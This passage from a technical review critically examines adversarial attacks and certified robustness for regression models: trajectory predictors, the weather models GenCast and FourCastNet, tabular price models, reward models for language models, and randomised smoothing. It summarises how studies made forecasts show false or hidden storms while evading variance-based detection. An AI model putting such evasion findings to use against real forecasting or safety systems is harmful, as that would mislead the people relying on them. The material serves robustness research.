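| Positions, with limits from the data as in the 2022 study | 3.073 | 49.4 | 0.71 |
| Controls | 1.030 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Controls, with the future path also limited | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Both position attacks stayed within 0.9 metres of the original path, but a car following the altered paths would need an average acceleration of about five times gravity and turns with a radius of about 5 centimetres. The large errors these attacks caused are therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a real car.

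The third row is a weak test of the 2022 method, however. As Schumann and colleagues acknowledge, the simulator data include collisions, whose extreme accelerations loosen any limit based on the data. The positions were also only 0.1 seconds apart, while those in the 2022 study were 0.2 or 0.5 seconds apart. A given shift in position requires 25 times as much acceleration at 0.1-second intervals as at 0.5-second intervals. The result gives reason for caution about limits based on data, but it doesn't show that the attacks in the 2022 study were impossible to drive.

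The last row understates what the attacker can do. Under the same limits, an attack that aimed to maximise the error at the last position produced an average error of 0.581 metres. This is more than twice the 0.250 metres produced by the attack that targeted average error, so the latter must have missed stronger perturbations. Without a limit on the future path, the last-position attack reached 1.059 metres. Judging by the strongest attacks found, the limit therefore cuts the effect by about half rather than three quarters.

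Some of the remaining error may also come from correct predictions. Schumann and colleagues compare the predictions with the recorded future path, but the perturbation gives the attacker's car a slightly different one. The new path may lie up to 0.9 metres to the side, and the car may be further ahead or behind. An error of 0.25 metres could therefore mean that the model has correctly followed the change. Measuring the distance from the predictions to the perturbed future path would show whether it has.

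They also introduce an attack in which the other car is heading for a collision that the model fails to predict. When the attacker perturbed the controls, about 72% of the altered paths led to a collision. But the attack moved the past positions by less than 0.08 metres on average, and the predictions stayed about as close to the original future as they were without an attack. The collisions came mainly from what the car did afterwards. No model can tell from the past alone that a driver is about to swerve, so this result reflects a limit of prediction more than a weakness of Trajectron++.

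### Imposing the limits after the search

In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed limits taken from a dataset don't suit cars travelling at different speeds. They also found that perturbing the controls lets the path drift from the original, leaving an unnatural join where the recorded future begins.

One method first searches for damaging positions within 1 metre of the original, without checking whether a car could drive through them. It then simulates a car steering towards those positions, aiming for a point further ahead the faster it goes. The simulation limits how quickly the path's curvature can change, to approximate the limits of real steering. The simulated path ends at the first position of the recorded future, so it joins the recorded path.

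Across five combinations of model and dataset, the attack raised the average error by 120% and the error at the last position by 82%. The simulated car only approximates the positions the search found. The method doesn't search again among drivable paths, so, as with shrinking, a stronger drivable attack may exist.

*DTP-Attack* sets no physical limits on its search. It looks for the smallest perturbation by starting with an altered path whose error exceeds a chosen threshold, then moving that path step by step as close to the original as it can while keeping the error above the threshold. The paper argues that fixed limits make searches get stuck on poor solutions, and that a path close enough to the original will be realistic without them.

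How well this works depends on the time between recordings. The final perturbations were between 0.12 and 0.45 metres, in data with positions recorded every 0.5 seconds. At that interval, shifting a single position by 0.45 metres needs an acceleration of 3.6 m/s², which a car can manage. If positions were recorded every 0.1 seconds, the same shift would need 90 m/s².

An attack counted as a success only if it moved the prediction by at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road and its path satisfied the vehicle model from Yin and colleagues. Between 41% and 81% of attacks met both conditions. The average deviations were all just above the thresholds, which suggests that most failed attacks produced paths that the vehicle model rejected. If so, keeping a path close to the original was often not enough to make it drivable.

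*DTP-Attack* also reports that average errors rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times their original size. As in any search for the smallest perturbation, these multiples mostly reflect the thresholds. On Apolloscape, for instance, the threshold was 3.5 metres and the attacked errors were 4.23 and 4.68 metres. Perturbation size is the better measure here. The attack needed its largest perturbation, 0.45 metres, against the version of Trajectron++ with a map, where it also had its lowest success rate. This agrees with the 2022 finding that maps make a model more robust.

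### Weather data and measurement error

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere, with values such as temperature, wind and pressure at points on a global grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short-range forecast made from the previous estimate. Both the observations and the forecast contain errors, so an attacker can hide a perturbation within the uncertainty that forecasters already expect.

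Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, build their constraint on this uncertainty. They attack GenCast, a forecasting model from Google whose parameters are public. Let δᵥ be the changes to one variable, such as temperature, across the grid. For every variable, they require

mean of δᵥ = 0 and standard deviation of δᵥ ≤ ε

The first condition stops the attacker from making the whole world warmer or windier. The second compares the perturbation with the background error, which is the difference between the short-range forecast and the final estimate. The researchers limit the increase in noise to 0.25% of that error's standard deviation. They chose this figure to represent an attacker who controls one of about a hundred weather satellites, arguing that an average satellite contributes more than 1% of the total observation error.

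It is not entirely clear what the 0.25% measures. In the formula, ε limits the added noise, but "increase in noise" could also mean the rise in total noise. The two differ greatly because independent errors combine by adding their squares. Added noise of 0.25% would raise the total by about 0.0003%, whereas a 0.25% rise in the total would require added noise of about 7%. Both amounts are small compared with the background error.

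The constraint limits the overall size of the changes but not their number. According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the formula would allow it to change every value slightly. Like the root mean square bound on optical flow attacks, the constraint also sets no separate limit on the change at any one point. The grid has 65,160 points, so an attacker who used the whole allowance for a surface variable at one point could change the value there by about 255ε (√65,160 × ε). Such an outlier might fail the checks that forecasting centres already run on incoming data.

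### False storms and hidden ones

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the data two days before that date and tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. An event counted as extreme if it exceeded a threshold based on the 99th percentile of yearly maximum deviations from normal weather.

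On average, the attack required a noise level of about 0.08% to produce predictions of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. It needed somewhat more noise at sites further from the equator. At the full 0.25%, it raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours.

The attack could also hide real events. In tests on past data, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. When it hid the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast temperature around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which the researchers call unnaturally mild. The constraint applies only to the input, so a perturbation that passes for ordinary noise can still produce a forecast a meteorologist would question. The attacker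 could avoid this by aiming for a specific, believable temperature.

Imgrund and colleagues used a statistical test for excess variance to see whether a defender could detect the altered data. They assumed that the defender knew the normal amount of noise exactly, although no forecasting centre does. The test would detect 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. Two earlier attack methods needed more noise to produce extreme forecasts, and the test would detect between 46% and more than 99.99% of those attacks.

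The researchers describe this as the best case for the defender, but that is true only for tests of variance. The calculation treats the perturbation as random noise, but an optimised perturbation has structure, so a test that looked for unusual patterns across neighbouring points, or between pressure and wind, might do better. The low detection rates are good evidence that the attack adds little noise, but weaker evidence that no test could detect it.

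The experiments also altered the finished estimate on the grid. A real attacker could change only the observations that go into it, and the intended perturbation would have to survive being combined with data from all the other sources. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their small noise limit allows for it. They did not run the attack through a data assimilation system to test whether false observations could produce the same perturbations.

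### Choosing which variables and regions to alter

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, limit the location and shape of the perturbation instead of its overall size. Their method, WAAPO, alters the initial conditions of FourCastNet, a model that predicts 20 variables at about a million grid points. It has four constraints:

- only chosen variables may change, such as the temperature 2 metres above the ground
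- only a chosen region may change, such as part of South America
- no variable may exceed a ceiling, set at its highest value in a five-day forecast
- neighbouring points may not differ too sharply

The method enforces the first two constraints exactly, by setting all other changes to zero. The last two are only weighted penalties, and they apply to the weather fields, not the perturbation. The third constraint does not penalize a large temperature rise at a cool location, as long as the result stays below the highest temperature anywhere on the map.

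In the experiments, the attacker tried to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. Changing only the temperature worked about as well as changing all 20 variables. When the attacker changed only the temperature over South America, the forecast there changed but didn't fully match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change. Without the smoothness penalty, the altered region was visible as a patch.

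They compare the size of each perturbation with random noise that earlier tests had found to have little effect on FourCastNet. The perturbation's total length was 0.565 times that of the noise for the temperature attack and 0.105 times for the regional one. These ratios are low because the attacks changed few values. The noise affected all 20 variables at every point, while each attack changed only one variable, and the regional attack changed it at only about 6% of the points. Among the values that did change, the typical change was about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the temperature attack and about twice as large in the regional one.

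This comparison also does not show whether the changes could pass for measurement error, because the noise was used to test the model's stability, not to estimate how inaccurate thermometers or satellites are. Arif and colleagues did not run a statistical detection test. They treat altering a single variable as a way to avoid notice, but atmospheric temperature is linked to pressure and wind, so a consistency check may detect a large temperature change that leaves the other two unchanged.

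## What limits a perturbation when the inputs are table columns or text?

Some columns in a table hold whole numbers, some hold categories, and some are calculated from other columns. A perturbation that is small in every column can therefore produce a row describing something that can't exist.

In an invented example, a model estimates house prices from the number of rooms, the floor area, the year built and the area per room (floor area divided by number of rooms). The estimate rises by €10,000 for each room, €2,000 for each square metre of floor area, €500 for each later year of construction and €4,000 for each square metre of area per room. In the training data, the four columns span 10 rooms, 200 square metres, 120 years and 100 square metres per room. With an ℓ∞ radius of 5% of each range, the attacker may change the inputs by up to 0.5 rooms, 10 square metres, 6 years and 5 square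 metres per room.

| Column | Recorded | Worst ℓ∞ perturbation | Worst valid perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Floor area (m²) | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Year built | 1985 | 1991 | 1985 |
| Area per room (m²) | 25 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Rise in the estimate | | €48,000 | €30,000 |

No house has 4.5 rooms, and 110 square metres divided by 4.5 is 24.4, not 30. A buyer can also look up the year of construction. Even a simple check would reject this record, so €48,000 overstates what the seller can gain. The last column of the table follows four further rules:

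- **Type:** the number of rooms must be whole, which leaves only 4 within this radius.
- **Range:** every value must be possible. This record passes, but for a house built in 2024 the same radius would allow 2030.
- **Fixed columns:** the year built can't change.
- **Relation:** the area per room must equal the area divided by the number of rooms.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and described the same kinds of rule. They illustrate a relation with a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attack on images only has to clip pixels to their valid range, but *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) points out that clipping is not enough for tables that mix column types.

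Categorical columns also cause a problem, because models usually receive a category as a group of columns with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. A house with gas heating might be (1, 0, 0). An ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 allows (0.95, 0.05, 0.05), which doesn't represent any heating system, but rules out a switch to electric heating, (0, 1, 0), which changes two entries by 1. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), most standard attacks changed the numerical columns and largely ignored the categorical ones. Only PGD consistently changed categories, altering about half of the entries. A valid switch alters just two entries per group, so changing half the entries in a group with more than four categories can't be valid.

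A valid perturbed record may also have a different correct answer from the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. This alters a single column, but a lender would be right to treat the applicant differently.

### Searching among valid records

Searching without the extra rules and repairing the result afterwards can miss a valid perturbation that changes the estimate more. With the radius doubled to 10%, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of the house has 5 rooms and 120 square metres. After the year is restored and the area per room is recalculated as 24 square metres, the estimate rises by €46,000. A record with 4 rooms and 120 square metres is also valid and raises the estimate by €60,000. The fifth room adds €10,000 directly but takes away €24,000 by making the rooms smaller. The search added it because it treated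 the number of rooms and the area per room as independent.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) use attacks that apply the rules during the search. They first run a version of PGD that turns each rule into a penalty, subtracts the penalties from the loss it maximises, and repairs the record after every step. They then run a slower genetic search on the records where PGD failed. On a credit dataset with 28 columns and nine rules, two foundation models classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the attacked records correctly, against 52.6% for the best specialised model. Attacks that obeyed the rules could therefore still do much damage, at least with the study's large radius of 0.5.

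It is hard to write rules by hand for which values can occur together when a table has hundreds of columns. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts the rules from the data by finding combinations of values that almost never occur. In data on phishing websites, for example, a page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external links. The attack first searches for a record that makes the model err and respects each column's type and range. It then uses a logic solver to adjust the record so that it also satisfies the extracted rules. The attack limits both the largest change, scaled to each column, and the number of columns changed.

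A rule found in data may describe what is common rather than what is possible, as with limits taken from recorded driving. If the data contains no small house with six rooms, the system may rule out such houses, although they exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore check both how many genuine records satisfy the rules and how many invalid ones break them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also showed that much of the apparent robustness in earlier work came from weak searches. Other researchers had found that attacks rarely succeeded when they had to follow rules learned from the data, and concluded that such rules make models more robust. With the same type of rule, Ben-Tov and colleagues' search produced valid, misclassified records in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60% before.

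### When invalid attacks raise the score

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show how invalid records can distort a robustness score. They tested a CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 1,000 records of network traffic. The model classified the records into four classes using two numerical and two categorical columns, and its accuracy without an attack was over 99%.

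One set of attacks was fitted to tables and kept whole numbers whole and categories valid. The other contained attacks in their original form, mostly designed for images. The robustness score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (S + M + A) / 3

S is the percentage of records pushed into the attacker's chosen class, M is the percentage whose predicted class changed, and A is the percentage of the original accuracy lost. Silva and colleagues lower S and M if the altered records are far from the originals, and count invalid categories as extra distance.

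| Attacks | Average over all attacks | Strongest attack for each term |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to tables | 65 | 13 |
| Unfitted | 83 | 73 |

The model looks more robust under the attacks not fitted to tables because of the discount. The original HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. The typical distance was 147, far beyond the threshold of about 4, so the discount reduced 81.8% to 0.12%. The version fitted to tables changed 42.9% of the predictions and received no discount.

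In effect, the score treats an invalid record as a failed attack, which raises the score. But an invalid record is not evidence of robustness, because it doesn't show how the model would respond to a valid one. Without the discount, the same formula would give the unfitted attacks an average score of about 45. Because the discount doesn't apply to A, the score can't fall below about 67 when S and M are close to zero, even if the attacks destroy all of the model's accuracy. Silva and colleagues label a score of 67 "robust" on their scale. They warn that the score of 83 shows how a user can misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks.

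However, the gap between 65 and 83 doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because only the fitted set included A2PM, an attack suited to tables and by far the strongest. Without it, the average score for the fitted attacks rises to about 82, almost the same as for the unfitted ones. The average also includes an attack that never changed a prediction, and adding more weak attacks would make the model look even more robust. The figure of 13 is more useful because it reflects the strongest valid attacks found.

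None of these scores applies to regression, because all three terms depend on classes. The rules still apply, because they concern the inputs and not the type of prediction. An evaluator of a house-price model could discard the invalid records and report the largest deviation among the valid ones, or the share of houses for which a valid record causes a deviation above the tolerance τ. Little existing work covers regression. Of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, 58 target classification. They describe one exception, by Kong and Ge, that adapts I-FGSM to cause the largest change in a regression model's output within a bound.

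### Limiting what the attacker spends

Valid changes can differ greatly in how hard they are to make. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for tables the main limit should be the attacker's cost, not distance. In their example, a fraudster wants to get a payment past a detector that sees the amount and the type of phone. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 counts as noticeable, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. The fraudster does know what another phone costs. They therefore replace the radius with a budget:

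maximise loss(f(x′), y) subject to c(x, x′) ≤ budget

Here x′ is the altered record, y is the original label, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. Costs can be defined for changes to categorical values and added across columns. They can also depend on the direction of a change. A seller can report three rooms instead of four by leaving one out, but reporting five may require a new partition wall. Both changes have the same size under any p-norm.

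Some attacks also earn more than others, such as a fraudulent payment of $2,000 rather than $200. In a second version, the attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches a set margin. If the gain doesn't depend on how the attacker alters the record, each record has its own budget, equal to its gain minus the margin. Kireev and colleagues tested both versions on three binary classification datasets and found that training against the same budget for every record can reduce robustness to attackers who care more about valuable records.

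In regression, the attacker's gain often depends on the prediction itself. If buyers pay what the house-price model estimates, the worst valid perturbation at the 5% radius earns the seller €30,000. If a false floor plan costs €2,000 and carries a 10% chance of a €50,000 fine, the expected profit is €23,000. Because gain and cost are both in euros, the penalty problem needs no arbitrary weight here.

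A defender rarely knows the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower limit on those costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker who can make changes cheaply also withstands one who has to pay more. If the limit is far too low, though, the test will include attacks that nobody could afford. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds that changes still need to be hard to notice where people check records by hand, as research with a major bank had shown. If the defender can estimate the risk of detection, including it in the cost, as with the fine, accounts for this requirement.

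### Training a regression model against people who respond to it

The model in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* is designed for regression from the start. It treats training as a game in which a developer chooses the weights w of a linear model, and people who know those weights then alter their records. Each of these people wants a particular prediction, such as a price above the true value. The developer solves

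minimise over w the largest value, over X in S(w), of (mean squared error on ordinary records + mean squared error on the altered records X)

The errors on the altered records are measured against their true labels. S(w) is the set of best responses, the altered records that bring the predictions as close as possible to the attackers' targets while staying similar enough to the originals. The problem is called bilevel because the attackers' choice of X is an optimisation inside another optimisation.

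An attacker may have several equally good responses, and the developer assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the model. Suppose a house is worth €370,000, the seller's target is €400,000, and the closest predictions the seller can obtain are €390,000 and €410,000. Both are €10,000 from the target, but €410,000 is further from the true value, so the developer prepares for that one.

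This assumption does not affect the developer's loss for the linear model in the study. The model's columns can take any value, so the reachable predictions form an interval, and only one of them is closest to the target. Different records may produce that prediction, but the developer's error is the same for all of them. The assumption would matter if some columns had to hold whole numbers, because the reachable predictions could then have gaps.

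The similarity limit also restricts the mix of changes but not their size. The study uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 if they point the same way. Doubling every entry doesn't change the direction, so a record of 4 rooms and 100 square metres has a similarity of 1 with a record of 8 rooms and 200 square metres. The study's linear model has no constant term, so its prediction would double too. An evaluator who wants to restrict the size of changes would need a radius as well.

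The experiments used 4,898 wines with 11 measurements and a quality score, and 414 houses with six features and a sale price. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and altered 10% of the test records, aiming for predictions two standard deviations above the true values. They compared the bilevel model with ordinary linear regression and with an earlier game-based method that doesn't limit how much attackers can change a record.

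The bilevel model had the lowest error on both datasets when it required a similarity of at least 0.95 and trained against very few altered records (one for wine, two for houses). With more altered records, its error rose to about that of ordinary regression, except that for houses it was also low with 13 to 23. The researchers conclude that training against an attacker that is too strong makes a model overly cautious.

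This study gives limited evidence that the defense protects the model. It plots the errors without reporting their values, and the best settings were chosen on the same test data used for the comparison. Only about eight of the test houses were altered. The test attacks also targeted an initial set of weights instead of the defended model's, even though the method assumes that attackers respond to the model in use.

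In the housing results, no columns were fixed. The simulated sellers had to change the distance to the nearest station the most, while small changes to longitude and transaction date were enough. The study concludes that these two features are the easiest to exploit. But a buyer knows where the house is and when the sale takes place, so a seller could hardly falsify either.

### Edits that keep the meaning of a text

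Letters and words have no natural distance between them. Changing "cat" to "car" replaces only one letter but changes the meaning, while changing "cat" to "kitten" replaces most of the word but keeps much of the meaning. Evaluators can count edits, much as an ℓ0 bound counts changed entries, but they also require that the meaning stay the same, because deleting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The correct score should then stay the same, so the original score can serve as the reference value.

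Limits on text changes matter for reward models, which are a type of regression model. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score, which developers use to train language models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change to the text. Some used fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest targeted code, mathematics or safety.

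The limits depended on the kind of change. Typing errors affected one letter in 30% of the words, or swapped two neighbouring letters in 50%. Texts with deleted words and texts translated into Spanish and back had to score at least 0.7 for similarity to the original, as measured by a separate language model. That model can miss a change in meaning, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that paraphrases and similar changes preserve the exact meaning.

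Some changes, such as adding needless quotation marks, might also justify a slightly different score because they make the style worse. Wu and colleagues therefore compare pairs of responses, one better than the other. They usually make the same kind of change to both and check whether the model still prefers the better one.

In the original mathematics examples, every correct response put its final answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy in choosing the better response from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to give boxed answers higher scores. Under several other changes, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that score each response separately, the most accurate on the original texts was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

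These figures measure only ranking, so they can miss large errors in the scores. If a change lowers the scores of two responses from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.2, the ranking accuracy stays the same, although both scores have moved by 0.4. Wu and colleagues found large shifts in the scores even where the accuracy barely fell, and they warn that such shifts could make training unstable. They designed the changes by hand without searching for the worst one for each model, so an attacker could probably do more damage.

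To make a reward model more robust, they trained it on paraphrased responses ỹ as well as the originals y, minimising the average of

(f(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (f(x, y) − f(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt and s is the score the model should give. The second term penalises any difference between the scores for a response and its paraphrase. The table shows how often the model scored the better response higher.

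| Type of text | Standard: original | Standard: changed | Robust: original | Robust: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The robust model loses less accuracy when the text is changed, for every type of text, but partly because its accuracy starts lower. For chat, the loss shrinks from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and 3.1 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on the original texts. For safety, the robust model is less accurate on both the original and the changed texts, so its smaller loss is no benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the safety result is due to the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data.

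The benefit also extended to changes the model had not seen in training. On difficult chat, the loss from paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the loss from all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. When Wu and colleagues used the robust model to choose or train on a language model's responses, another language model preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later compared its training method, Crome, with two others on the same benchmark.

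## Can a model be proven stable within the bound?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is stable, so some researchers look for a certificate instead. For a model f and an input x, a certificate guarantees that

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R

where τ is the output tolerance and R the certified radius. In other words, the worst-case deviation D(R) is at most τ. A single perturbation within R that moves the prediction further would refute the certificate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) counts adversarial training, which comes with no such proof, as empirical evidence only.

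An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose an attack shifts a flat's estimated price by more than €5,000 with a perturbation of length 0.3, and a certificate for the same tolerance has R = 0.1. The smallest harmful perturbation then has a length between 0.1 and 0.3, and a better attack or proof would narrow that range. A small certified radius is weak evidence that a model is fragile, because the proof may be loose.

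### Limiting the slope

The simplest certificate uses an upper limit L on the model's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The certified radius R is then τ/L. For the linear flat model, L is 48.2 (in thousands of euros), so a tolerance τ of €5,000 gives R = 5/48.2, or 0.104. This radius is exact because the model is equally steep everywhere.

For a large neural network, the exact constant is too hard to compute. A faster method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiplies these factors, but the result can be far too high. Suppose one layer copies an input into two units and the next layer subtracts 0.9 times the second copy from the first. The output changes by only 0.1 for each unit of input. The layers' stretching factors are √2 and √1.81, and their product is 1.90, so the certified radius is 19 times smaller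 than it could be. The product doesn't account for the two copies nearly canceling, and such errors can multiply from layer to layer.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) notes that Lipschitz methods usually need the model's parameters and scale poorly to deep networks. Most recent work on certified regression avoids both problems by changing the model that makes the predictions.

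### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs. In its basic form for regression, the smoothed prediction is the average

g(x) = average of f(x + e), with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The method adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. If two inputs are close together compared with σ, their noisy copies cover almost the same region, so the model's average outputs over those copies can't differ much unless its individual outputs vary greatly.

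The decision tree raises a price by €10,000 once the floor area is overstated by more than 0.1 on the common scale. With σ = 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies of the true record fall beyond the jump, so the smoothed price is €3,085 above the lower level. This share rises gradually as the overstatement grows, so the smoothed price has no jump and doesn't rise by €5,000 until the overstatement reaches 0.27.

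The method became popular for classifiers after *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for it. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the model gives most often to noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the paper's smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 49% of test images for perturbations of length up to 0.5. No other certified defence had been feasible on that dataset.

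Smoothing needs no access to the parameters and no retraining, although a model that performs badly on noisy inputs will give poor averages. Its main drawback is that certification is slow. If one prediction takes 10 milliseconds and a certificate needs 10,000 noisy copies, running them one after another takes 100 seconds. Parallel hardware shortens this, but a car that has to react within a fraction of a second may still be unable to certify each prediction. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys the original model has no guarantee.

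### Replacing the average with a median

An average is sensitive to extreme outputs. If a model predicts €300,000 for 99 noisy copies of a record and €1.3 million for one more, the average is €310,000, which is outside a tolerance of €5,000, while the median is still €300,000.

Chiang and colleagues used medians in 2020 to certify object detectors, which predict the coordinates of boxes around objects. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, give the guarantee in a general form. For any perturbation shorter than R, the smoothed prediction stays between two quantiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original input:

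lower quantile at Φ(−R/σ), upper quantile at Φ(R/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With σ = 0.5, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles when R = 0.25, and the 16th and 84th when R = 0.5. To certify a given τ, the evaluator finds the largest R at which both limits are within τ of the median.

The proof uses the fact that moving the centre of normal noise from x by a distance R can raise an event's probability from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). The probability that an output falls below the lower quantile is at most Φ(−R/σ) when the noise is centred at x, so after the move it is at most Φ(0), or one half. The median therefore can't drop below the lower quantile, and the same argument shows that it can't rise above the upper one.

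Medians handle outliers well but keep large jumps. In the tree example, the median of the noisy outputs stays at the lower price until the overstatement passes 0.1, because until then most of the noisy copies get that price. It then jumps by the full €10,000, so median smoothing leaves the certified radius at 0.1.

Jiang and colleagues used the guarantee to protect watermarks, hidden strings of bits that identify AI-generated images. They treated the share of correctly decoded bits as the number to predict. An attacker has to push this share below a detection threshold to remove a watermark and raise it to forge one, so only the lower limit matters for removal and only the upper limit for forgery. This regression approach did better than smoothing each bit as a separate classification because it accounts for correlations between the bits.

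### Guarantees that hold with a chosen probability

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, proposed a weaker kind of certificate. It allows a prediction to leave the accepted range occasionally, as long as it stays inside with at least a chosen probability P, whatever the perturbation within R. Let p_A be the probability that the model's output on a noisy copy of the original input is acceptable. Then

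R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P))

The formula follows from the same property of normal noise, which is that moving the centre by R can lower the probability from p_A to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ). With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.52. If p_A is only 0.85, there is no certificate, because the model already misses the 90% target without an attack.

This result applies to a single run on a noisy input. Rekavandi and colleagues found it harder to certify the average of many runs. If outputs are unbounded, they could describe the distribution of the average but could not derive a radius from it. If all outputs lie in a known range, a certificate is possible for a very large number of runs, under a further assumption about the average of the acceptable outputs. For a limited number of runs, the user has to widen the accepted range, because the acceptable outputs might otherwise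 all lie at its edge, and one unacceptable output could then push the average outside it.

The next method from Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024), sorts the outputs, drops a share α from each end to remove outliers, and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If no more than a share α of the outputs are unacceptably high or low, trimming removes them all, so the average of the rest must be acceptable.

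For example, take 50 noisy copies, each with a 90% chance of giving an acceptable output. Without trimming, the proof requires all 50 outputs to be acceptable, which has a probability of about 0.5%. Trimming 15% from each end raises the guaranteed probability to 94%, and trimming 20% raises it to 99%. With 20% trimming, the trimmed average reaches P = 0.9 if each output is acceptable with probability 0.855. Using 0.855 instead of 0.9 in the formula above also raises the certified radius from 0.52 to 0.63.

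A 90% guarantee may be enough for a price estimate that someone will check, but it is less suitable for control systems. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) argue in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that working most of the time is not sufficient for such systems. The probability also applies to each output separately. If a model predicts 12 future positions, or 24 coordinates, and each coordinate is acceptable with probability 0.9, there may be no perturbed input for which the whole path is reliably acceptable. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole path without further assumptions would require a probability of about 99.6% for each coordinate, which shrinks the radius.

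### What the prediction stays close to

The certificates also use different reference values.

| Method | Smoothed prediction | Reference value | Guarantee for perturbations within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | median | the outputs on noisy copies of the original input | always between two of their quantiles |
| RS-Reg | a single noisy run, or an average | recorded outcome | within τ with probability at least P |
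| α-smoothing | trimmed average | usually the unsmoothed prediction f(x) | within τ with probability at least P |
| Zhang and Frank | average | smoothed prediction g(x) | always within τ |

All four rely on figures estimated from random samples, so each guarantee also has a chance of failing because of an unlucky sample.

The formal definition of α-smoothing uses the recorded outcome, but in practice the user sets the accepted range around f(x), since the outcome of a new case is unknown. For a camera that estimates its position in an area 100 metres square, Rekavandi and colleagues suggest that a user might accept deviations of up to 0.5 metres. Zhang and Frank object that f(x) is not the prediction the system uses. They add that centring the range on the smoothed prediction would invalidate the proof, because that prediction comes from the same random outputs that the method then checks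 against the range.

Addressing the first objection at most doubles the tolerance. If the smoothed predictions before and after an attack are both within τ of f(x), they are within 2τ of each other. With P = 0.9, both are within τ at least 80% of the time. The second problem also looks avoidable. An evaluator could calculate the centre from one set of noisy copies and estimate p_A from another, so that the centre is fixed before the counting begins, though this would take more runs of the model.

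### A certificate from the variance

Zhang and Frank certify the ordinary average around its own value, using the variance of the outputs on noisy copies. Let C be an upper bound on that variance. Their formula is

R = σ√log(1 + τ²/C)

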